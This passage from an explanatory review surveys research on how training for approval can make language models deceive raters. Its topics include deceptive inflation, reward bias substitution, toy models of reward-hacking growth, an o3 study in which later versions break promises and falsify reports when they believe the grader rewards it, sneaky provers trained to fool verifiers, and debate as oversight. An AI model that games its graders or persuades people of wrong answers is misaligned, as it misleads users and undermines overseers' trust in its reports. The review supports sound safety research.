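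Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than the truly best policy and makes the rater overestimate it more. They also define overjustification, in which a policy actually performs worse because it spends effort correcting a rater who underestimates it. For example, a successful installation may produce no message. A suspicious rater assumes the agent skipped it, so the agent turns on long logs that the user would prefer not to read. The agent reports nothing false, but it puts the rater's approval ahead of the user's interests.

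They prove that if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. Suppose the truly best policy is worth 10 but looks worth 9, while the best-looking policy is worth 8 but looks worth 11. Apparent value minus true value is −1 for the first policy and +3 for the second, and that increase requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

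A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, because they would know how often silence means a hidden failure. Real raters don't know this. Developers could instead model what raters see and believe, and use that model to infer the true reward from their scores. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, this method found the best policy under the true reward in three. In the fourth, the raters' scores fitted several reward functions, and no amount of data of the same kind could have shown which was right. Modeling real raters would be harder, since people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system.

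### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers often correct biases one at a time, for instance by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can shift a model from one bias to another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed from its starting level, so the penalty caused the shift.

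The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose the persuasive wrong answer scores 0.9 because it is long, and 1 of the 35 percentage points assigned to plainly wrong answers belongs instead to a short, confident wrong answer that raters score 0.85. At β = 0.02, most outputs are the long answer, and the short one appears 1.5 percent of the time. A length penalty that cuts the long answer's score to 0.7 raises accuracy to 83 percent, but the short wrong answer's share grows to 17 percent. If the penalty also lowers the correct answer's score by 0.05, because a good explanation needs some length, the short wrong answer's share reaches 71 percent and accuracy falls to 29 percent.

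Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers the true reward, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set. The harm appears in the answers the trained model gives, which differ from those in the set. They recommend testing the answers a model gives after optimization and tracking several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias. The agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues also targets a single bias, so it needs the same test.

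### Does training reach the optimum?

Most of these results describe the best policy for a given reward, but real training may stop far from it. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and exact optimization, and acknowledge that deployed systems have neither. Gao and colleagues mostly ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Without one, the best policy would give only the top-scoring answer to each question, so the policies they measured depended on when they stopped training.

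A model may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simple language models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. Training with a KL penalty taught them to produce valid outputs almost every time, but their outputs became less and less varied, and they ended up far from the optimal policy even though they could represent other policies much closer to it.

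Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model samples. If a persuasive falsehood starts with a probability of one in a billion, a training run that samples 10 million answers has about a 1 percent chance of producing it, unless earlier updates make it more likely. The formula for the optimal policy may still give that answer most of the probability. The policy that training finds can therefore depend as much on the path of training as on the location of the optimum.

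The formula also sets the probabilities for each question independently, but a network uses the same parameters for every question. Learning to persuade raters on one question may change its answers to others, including those that raters can check. The formula describes only how often a model gives each answer, so it cannot distinguish a model that predicts its raters' judgments from one that has learned their misconceptions as exceptions.

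## Models and a test of which strategy grows first

Training may take a very long time to reach the policy that earns the most reward, because a rare answer becomes more common only slowly, even if raters like it best. Toy models from 2026 quantify this delay. A related experiment on OpenAI's o3 tested whether, as training continues, a model's behavior comes to depend more on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the person, reward model or program that scores a model's answers.

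### Rare answers grow slowly

A softmax policy gives each answer i an adjustable score θ(i) and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(i) = exp(θ(i)) / Σ exp(θ(j)).

Policy-gradient training changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward R. Raising θ(i) increases π(i) at a rate of π(i) × (1 − π(i)) and decreases every other π(j) at a rate of π(i) × π(j). Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

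rate of change of θ(i) = π(i) × (r(i) − R).

The term in brackets is the answer's advantage over the average. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's earlier training shapes the effects of reinforcement learning, builds its toy models on this formula.

In the worked example with a KL penalty, raters scored the correct answer 0.8, the persuasive wrong one 0.9 and the plainly wrong one 0.2. The average reward before training is 0.595.

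| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | +0.205 | +0.123 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.05 | +0.305 | +0.015 |
| Plainly wrong | 0.35 | −0.395 | −0.138 |

The correct answer's score at first rises about eight times as fast as the persuasive one's, although the persuasive answer has the larger advantage. If k is the current odds of correct to persuasive, the persuasive answer's score starts to rise faster only when R reaches

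0.8 − 0.1 / (k − 1).

By then the plainly wrong answers have nearly vanished and the correct answer is barely better than average. Suppose there is no KL penalty and each training step adds the current rate of change to each score.

| Step | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Plainly wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 87% | 4% | 9% | 0.75 |
| About 200 | 98% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.80 |
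| About 750 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.85 |
| About 1,000 | 2% | 98% | 0.1% | 0.90 |

The persuasive answer's score starts to rise faster around step 200, but that answer becomes the more common one only around step 750. If training stopped at step 500, the model would be right about 97 percent of the time, even though the policy that earns the most reward is always wrong.

Starting odds matter far more here than they do for the best policy under a KL penalty, where making the persuasive answer ten times rarer only about halved the crossover. A persuasive answer that starts at 0.5 percent needs about 90,000 steps to catch up, more than a hundred times as many as one that starts at 5 percent. It falls further behind while the plainly wrong answers disappear, and then grows more slowly because the model so rarely gives it. Starting with a model that seldom says persuasive falsehoods could therefore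 protect well in a run of ordinary length. Real networks share parameters between answers, so the step counts themselves mean little.

### Ties go to whichever strategy starts ahead

If two answers a and b earn the same reward r, the formula gives

rate of change of log(π(a) / π(b)) = (π(a) − π(b)) × (r − R).

This is positive whenever a starts out more common and some worse answer remains. Geodesic calls the effect "rich-get-richer" and proves that the odds in favor of a keep rising. Suppose a starts at 30 percent of answers and b at 20 percent, and the other 50 percent earn nothing. By the time the answers that earn nothing have fallen to 1 percent, a has risen to 82 percent and b has fallen to 17 percent.

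Geodesic applies the same mathematics to the motives or habits of thought behind an answer. The reward for each is the average reward of the answers it produces, so two habits that do equally well in training behave like two answers with equal rewards. In its simulation, one habit usually failed the task, and two others succeeded equally often in training but did opposite things in new situations. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two successful habits had identical success rates throughout training, but only those in which the better habit started out more common behaved well in the new situations.

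This means that starting odds, like simplicity and speed, could break the tie between honesty and rater-pleasing when raters make no mistakes. Training would reinforce honesty in a pretrained model that reports what it takes to be true more often than it works out what a rater thinks, but it would reinforce rater-pleasing in a model that had already learned to tell people what they want to hear.

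Chance can also break the tie, because real training estimates the formula from a sample of answers. In the 60/5/35 example, a batch of eight answers contains no persuasive one about two-thirds of the time, and in those batches the persuasive answer's score does not change. Geodesic ran 20 simulations that started with no preference between two equally rewarded answers, and they ended with very different mixtures of the two. Larger batches and smaller steps made the results more similar.

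In another of Geodesic's simulations, the strategy with the higher reward started at a disadvantage. The model could attempt a task faithfully, which received an average reward of 0.8 because it could not do some tasks, or use a hack that always got 1. When the hack started out rare, the policy first learned to be faithful, then shifted sharply toward the hack. With small batches, some runs learned the hack early, even from starting points that had seemed safe in the version without sampling. Geodesic offers these models as aids to intuition and does not claim that language models behave the same way.

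A strategy can also spread without causing any of the reward. In a simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on an answer's quality. A separate trait still became more common when it correlated positively with quality, and rarer when the correlation was negative. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, tracked these changes. A habit of guessing the rater's opinion could spread this way if the model's better answers happened to include it. But a trait that no answer displayed could not spread, no matter how much reward it would have received.

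### Why variety might favor pleasing the grader

These models mostly involve a single task, but developers train on many at once. This may matter because, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues, a pattern of thought that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more circumstances. Working out what the grader rewards, for example, might help with coding, essays and medical questions, while a trick for one kind of coding problem would help only with those problems.

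The forum post *Physics of RL* models this with an AI that, on each task, either reasons about reward or relies on skills specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. Some of what the AI learns on one task carries over to similar tasks, including the tendency to reason about reward. Reasoning about reward can win on a single task if it works better from the start, or if the AI gets better at it quickly enough to overtake the alternative.

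A simplified version shows why variety could matter. Let h be the share of attempts in which the AI reasons about the grader, x the success rate of those attempts and y the success rate of the others. With N equally similar tasks, and a fraction c of each update carrying over to every other task,

rate of change of log(h / (1 − h)) = M × h × (1 − h) × (x − y), where M = 1 + c × (N − 1).

Reasoning about the grader spreads only while x is larger than y, so it has to become common before the task-specific skills catch up. Suppose it starts at a small share h₀ and has an advantage of g for T steps, after which the advantage disappears. It takes about 1 / (M × g × h₀) steps to reach half of all attempts, so it wins the race if the number of tasks exceeds roughly

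N = 1 + (1 / (g × T × h₀) − 1) / c.

| Starting share of grader reasoning | Tasks needed (g = 0.2, T = 5,000, c = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 990 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 9,990 |

With ten times less grader reasoning at the start, it takes about ten times as many tasks for reward-seeking to grow first. On a plot with logarithmic scales, this boundary is nearly a straight line. *Physics of RL* reports a roughly straight boundary from its fuller simulations too, with a similar slope for several ways of arranging the tasks by similarity. If this held in real training, making reward-seeking rare at the start would not prevent it, because enough variety in the tasks could offset its rarity.

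The simplified version lets the total amount of training grow with the number of tasks. If developers instead divide a fixed amount among N tasks, the spread of grader reasoning and the growth of task-specific skills slow by the same factor, so the boundary does not move, provided that the run is long enough to settle which grows first.

In this version, the result depends on grader reasoning transferring better than competing strategies. If task-specific skills transferred just as well, they would catch up M times sooner, and N would drop out of the condition. *Physics of RL* describes a somewhat looser requirement for its simulations with varied tasks: reasoning about reward must help on average and transfer no worse than direct skills. The post also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward. It calls this assumption unrealistic,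 and dropping it would make reward-seeking more likely to win. A commenter suggested adding a penalty for learning each strategy, in which case reasoning about the grader might not be worth learning if it only worked on top of the ordinary skill.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare explanations they have so far mostly debated in words. The team checked it against several reinforcement-learning set-ups and models.

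### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

On tasks where the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves the user behaves the same as one that serves the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing the model's beliefs. It defines reward-seeking as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is only one form of rater-pleasing, since a model could also absorb its raters' misconceptions without representing the raters.

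The researchers took four versions of o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such behavior to imitate. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize a test and answer accordingly.

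The documents had to set two parties against each other. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that switched to comprehensions might then have been trying to please the user. With the parties in conflict, the measure for each coding style is

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it),

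where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which make six pairs. Testing each pair on three coding styles in both directions took 36 trained copies per version. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favor trended upward over the four versions. For all three pairs that included the grader, Højmark and colleagues estimated a probability, rounded to 1.000, that the gap grew between the earliest and latest versions. For the other three pairs, the probabilities were 0.623, 0.835 and 0.980, although those gaps changed much less.

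The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and user had grown was only 0.171. On ten added tasks that put the model in awkward situations, such as having to report bad safety data, 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader gave a probability above 0.95.

A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model could finish a coding task only by using a certain editing tool, but to get the access it needed for the task, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders demand that the task be finished.

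| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's 87 percent was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. It stopped breaking them when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern, with a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

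### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems the method identified the right party each time, but on three other tests the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks it could cheat on. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on another open model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

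The late version of o3 might simply have used the documents more. It mentioned them more often in its reasoning, even when compared with early reasoning of equal length. On the ten added tasks, it mentioned them in about 11 percent of the longest samples, compared with about 1 percent for the early version. When the researchers counted only samples that recalled the preferences correctly, the probability that the gap had grown was still at least 0.997. But on each added task, at most 1.1 percent of the early version's samples met this condition, which left few for comparison.

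All the evidence of growth comes from one run of one model, which is the larger limitation. The tasks were mostly short programming problems, and the researchers had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably. They warn that a negative result on a new model could therefore mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its behavior.

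*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) already reports one such result. vigji tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues' warning applies to it, but it is still evidence against assuming that any reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

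The o3 results support the idea that sensitivity to the grader can grow during training. They do not test the claim about variety, because the early and late versions differ in how much training they had, and nobody compared runs with different numbers of tasks. They also do not show what happens with human raters, because the documents described an automated code grader.

### Honesty may transfer too

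The argument from variety compares a general strategy with narrow ones. A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Honesty is another example. "Report what you take to be true" works on every question a rater can ask, just as "work out what the rater will accept" does, so it is also a general strategy.

Some evidence suggests that honesty spreads. OpenAI found that rewarding a small amount of beneficial behavior made a model more truthful on unrelated tasks, even when the examples came from a single domain. That training deliberately rewarded good behavior, while the o3 run was aimed at capability. Neither experiment trained the two tendencies against each other, so the results cannot show which transfers further or grows faster.

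Whether a greater variety of subjects favors honesty or predicting the raters probably depends on the raters' errors. Suppose raters make 50 kinds of systematic error across many subjects. An otherwise honest policy could match these errors only by learning 50 exceptions, each from its own small set of examples, whereas a good model of the raters might cover them all. Adding subjects with new kinds of error would then favor predicting the raters. If raters judged the added subjects correctly, both policies would earn full reward there, and the one that was already more common would tend to extend its lead.

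## Experiments on which wrong answers pass as right

Raters judge a subject well only if its wrong answers are hard to pass off as right. For any task, it takes some effort to find the right answer, to make a wrong one look right, and to check an answer. For the model, effort means both the computation an answer takes and the training needed before the model can produce one. When right answers are easy to find and convincing wrong ones are hard to make, being right is the easier way to earn reward.

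### Three costs of an answer

| Task | Finding the right answer | Making a wrong one look right | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Low | Very high | Low |
| Code with thorough tests | Moderate | High | Low |
| Code with a few tests | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Summary of a long document | Moderate | Low | High |
| Medical or strategic advice | High | Low | Very high |

Both kinds of code are easy to check because a computer runs the tests, but a wrong program is far more likely to pass a few tests than many. A program that gives the wrong output for 5 percent of inputs passes three randomly chosen tests 86 percent of the time, but passes a hundred only 0.6 percent of the time. Even a hundred tests would almost never catch a program that fails on one input in a million. If the model can see the tests, it can write a program that stores the expected outputs instead of solving the problem,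 which takes about three lines of code for three tests.

When checking an answer takes a lot of work, raters take shortcuts, and a wrong answer passes if the shortcut misses the error. Suppose a summary of a 200-page report makes 20 claims and one of them is invented. A rater who has time to look up only two, picked at random, has a one in ten chance of finding the invented claim, and judges the other 18 by how they sound. With medical or strategic advice, the rater may have no way to look up whether it is right. The outcome may take years to arrive, and good advice can still turn out badly.

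The effect on reward is easy to calculate. Suppose an honest attempt is right with probability s. Raters accept right answers with probability a, honest mistakes with probability b, and wrong answers written to persuade with probability c. The honest policy earns s × a + (1 − s) × b on average, and a policy that always persuades earns c. If a is larger than b, honesty earns more when

s > (c − b) / (a − b).

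With some invented acceptance rates, this gives:

| Task | a | b | c | Honesty earns more if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 | More than 1% of the time |
| Code with thorough tests | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | More than 3% of the time |
| Code with a few tests | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | More than 90% of the time |
| Summary of a long document | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | More than 67% of the time |
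| Medical or strategic advice | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Never |

A conditional policy, which gives the right answer when the model has one and a persuasive wrong answer when it doesn't, earns (1 − s) × (c − b) more than an honest policy. For code with a few tests, that is about 2 percentage points if the model solves 95 percent of problems, and over 22 points if it solves half. Training therefore gives the model little incentive to adopt the conditional policy when tasks are easy, and more as they get harder.

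### Why easy checking is not enough

Many plans for supervising capable AI rely on the verification-generation gap, the difference between how hard an answer is to produce and how hard it is to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explain it through complexity theory. Computers can quickly solve problems in the class P, while for problems in the class NP they can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes trial and error, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Similarly, people can reward a robot for a good backflip without being able to do one.

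In NP, however, the check must also reject every piece of evidence offered for a false claim. For example, no wrong pair of factors multiplies to 8,051. People's judgments don't guarantee this. A rater who approves everything accepts all the right answers with very little effort but catches no wrong ones. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to detect.

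People also can't judge some answers without seeing an alternative. If someone asks where to go on vacation and the model suggests Alaska, the person can't tell whether a better destination exists. In debate, an opponent can suggest Bali so that the person can compare the two, and the model can then reply that the person's passport won't arrive in time.

In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle very large questions. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. This method fails on an obfuscated argument, because Bob doesn't know which part is wrong.

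Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this holds. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that it may depend on the judge's ability. Debate could help judges above some threshold correct their biases, but with judges below it the winning strategy would be to exploit those biases.

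### One advisor or two opponents

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI advisor argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. They typically tell the advisor to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is closer than debate to ordinary training on ratings, where a rater also sees no opponent's case.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people about science-fiction stories they had not read. The AI debaters and advisors had the full text and could quote from it, and software marked the genuine quotes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many judges already had opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had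 Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known technologies. Across their experiments, 507 people served as judges.

| Study | Accuracy without and with a single advisor | Accuracy without and with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% and 78% | 60% and 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% and 60.0% | 63.2% and 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% and 48.8% | 41.3% and 57.6% |

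Debate did better each time. In the last row, though, the judges started below chance, so guessing at random would have given them almost 9 of the 16 points they gained.

Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar judges deliberated in groups, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

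Style can also change a judge's verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. These techniques shifted verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study could not establish the effect of any single technique. It also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

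### Does persuasion favor the true side?

If training rewards winning, debaters will become more persuasive, so it matters whether this helps them more when they argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive mainly through best-of-n sampling, in which another model picked the most convincing of up to 16 arguments. In debates judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the added persuasiveness helped models more when they argued for the right answer, and the judge became more accurate.

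With a single advisor, by contrast, advisors defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Human judges usually erred in debates because the honest side had chosen poor quotes, and with an advisor because they had failed to draw out the quotes that would have exposed the error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar finding from an earlier study, where the advisor caused many errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

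Much of this success may depend on the quotes. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could make up a different story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with AI judges, and on most of them the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat a single advisor, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. The side with the right answer had an advantage throughout. This advantage grew slightly as debaters became more persuasive on the tasks with a hidden text, but it did not clearly grow on the others.

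They also looked at cases where the advisor was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. It was right on 71 to 88 percent of these questions, depending on the type of task, and judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. Judges caught its own mistakes less often than wrong answers it had been told to defend, probably because models make their mistakes on harder questions. In the formula above, b can be higher than c, and then persuasion gains nothing over an honest attempt, though the model would still earn reward for its errors.

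An independent critic can help even when no information is hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. For three of five pairs of debater and judge models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. Further rebuttals after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

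The other two pairs showed no benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges checked the solution much less often once they had the criticism, which they treated as evidence instead of a claim to test.

### Persuading people who don't know the answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often people accept true and false answers. People answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and were right about half the time. Each person then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for the answer the researchers assigned. In the first experiment, with 123 people, the model always argued against the person's original answer to the last question. It persuaded 76 percent of people when it was right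 and 82 percent when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on that question was 51 percent before the conversations and 47 percent after.

With acceptance rates so close, a model gets almost no extra reward for being right. But the researchers had chosen the last question because the person was unsure of it, with an average confidence of 21 percent. In the opening conversation, where people had been confident, the model persuaded 81 percent of them to accept true answers and 61 percent to accept false ones, though this difference could also be chance. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident. Raters often have no firm opinion on the questions for which developers most need honest answers.

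Experience with the advisor helped only when people learned the right answers. People in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, yet an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of them the fifth time. Without feedback, a consistently wrong advisor persuaded people 48 percent of the time, and a consistently right one 38 percent. Raters often don't get feedback either, because developers rely on ratings most where they have no answer key.

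One experiment suggests that current models are better than people at persuading others of wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans with an incentive to persuade tried to sway people taking a quiz for a reward. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for right answers, which raised quiz takers' accuracy, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered it. Judging from the text of the conversations, Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction, which takes no knowledge of the subject.

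### Training a model to write convincing errors

All these experiments measure how easily existing models can mislead judges. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do so. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct.

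In each round of training, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trained against it in two roles. In the "helpful" role it received reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier scored highly. The next verifier started afresh and trained on a mixture that included the new solutions, so its training data contained the errors that the previous verifier had missed.

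The sneaky prover's errors were often blatant in early rounds but became hard to spot later. In one problem, two roommates split the cost of painting areas that total 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon. Each gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution is sound except that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the roommates would buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

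As the game improved the verifiers, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to produce wrong answers that passed. Larger verifiers were also harder to fool. With a verifier a hundredth the size of the prover, measured by computing power used in pretraining, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. A verifier a thousandth the size remained vulnerable until the fourth round. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20 percent.

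If the two roles develop different styles, a verifier may also learn to score solutions by style without looking for errors. This happened with a version of the reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion, and the verifiers trained with it did not steadily become harder to fool.

The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge in later rounds, even though its training used only the small verifier. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. That finding comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected it.

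Training for correct answers alone gave the highest accuracy, but the solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People then had trouble telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses by staying readable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by using one model to solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker model can check.

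For a capable model, solving a problem may be easier than faking a solution. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. In one test, they instructed the model to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes revealing this by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. With training, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, which the researchers suggest was an easier way to win. This happened with and without a critic, but without one, the model learned to exploit the judge as training continued, and its accuracy fell again.

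With ordinary instructions, accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with a critic, and 77.3 percent when a program checked the final answer against the correct one. The critic needed a word limit because, in preliminary runs without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A program that compares final answers can still reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number, whereas a proof checker examines every step. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, an author writes a theorem and a proof, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the rules. A proof may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check, and a model that can't find one can't earn the reward by sounding confident or persuasive.

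Suppose a model gets a sign wrong in the middle of a long proof. Lean rejects any step that depends on the mistake, but if the model writes the proof only in prose, mathematicians have to find the mistake by reading. It is easy to overlook in a fluent argument, and a rater who misses it rewards the model for a false result.

Even in Lean, a proof can pass the checker without proving what its readers think it proves. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a mathematician intended. A theorem whose assumptions contradict one another is also easy to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction. A model rewarded for proving its own translations of open problems could learn to write theorems of this kind.

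Developers can block this route by writing the theorem themselves and asking the model only for the proof. Someone still has to check that the theorem matches the original question, but that usually means reading a few lines and their definitions instead of a hundred pages of argument. Nobody knows how to write such a theorem for most medical or strategic advice.

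## What training for approval does to accuracy

Without a proof checker, developers mostly have to reward the answers that people approve of. Researchers can test how this affects accuracy by training a model for approval on questions whose correct answers are known but hidden from the raters. In the most disputed experiment of this kind, approval rose while accuracy hardly changed. A second team then found serious faults in the experiment's code. When that team repaired them in one of the three settings, training made the model much more accurate.

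### More approval, hardly more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

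The question task had two versions with different reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they first watched how people judge code. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

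After model training, 35 experienced readers judged answers to questions about a passage. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer or program came from before or after training.

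| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

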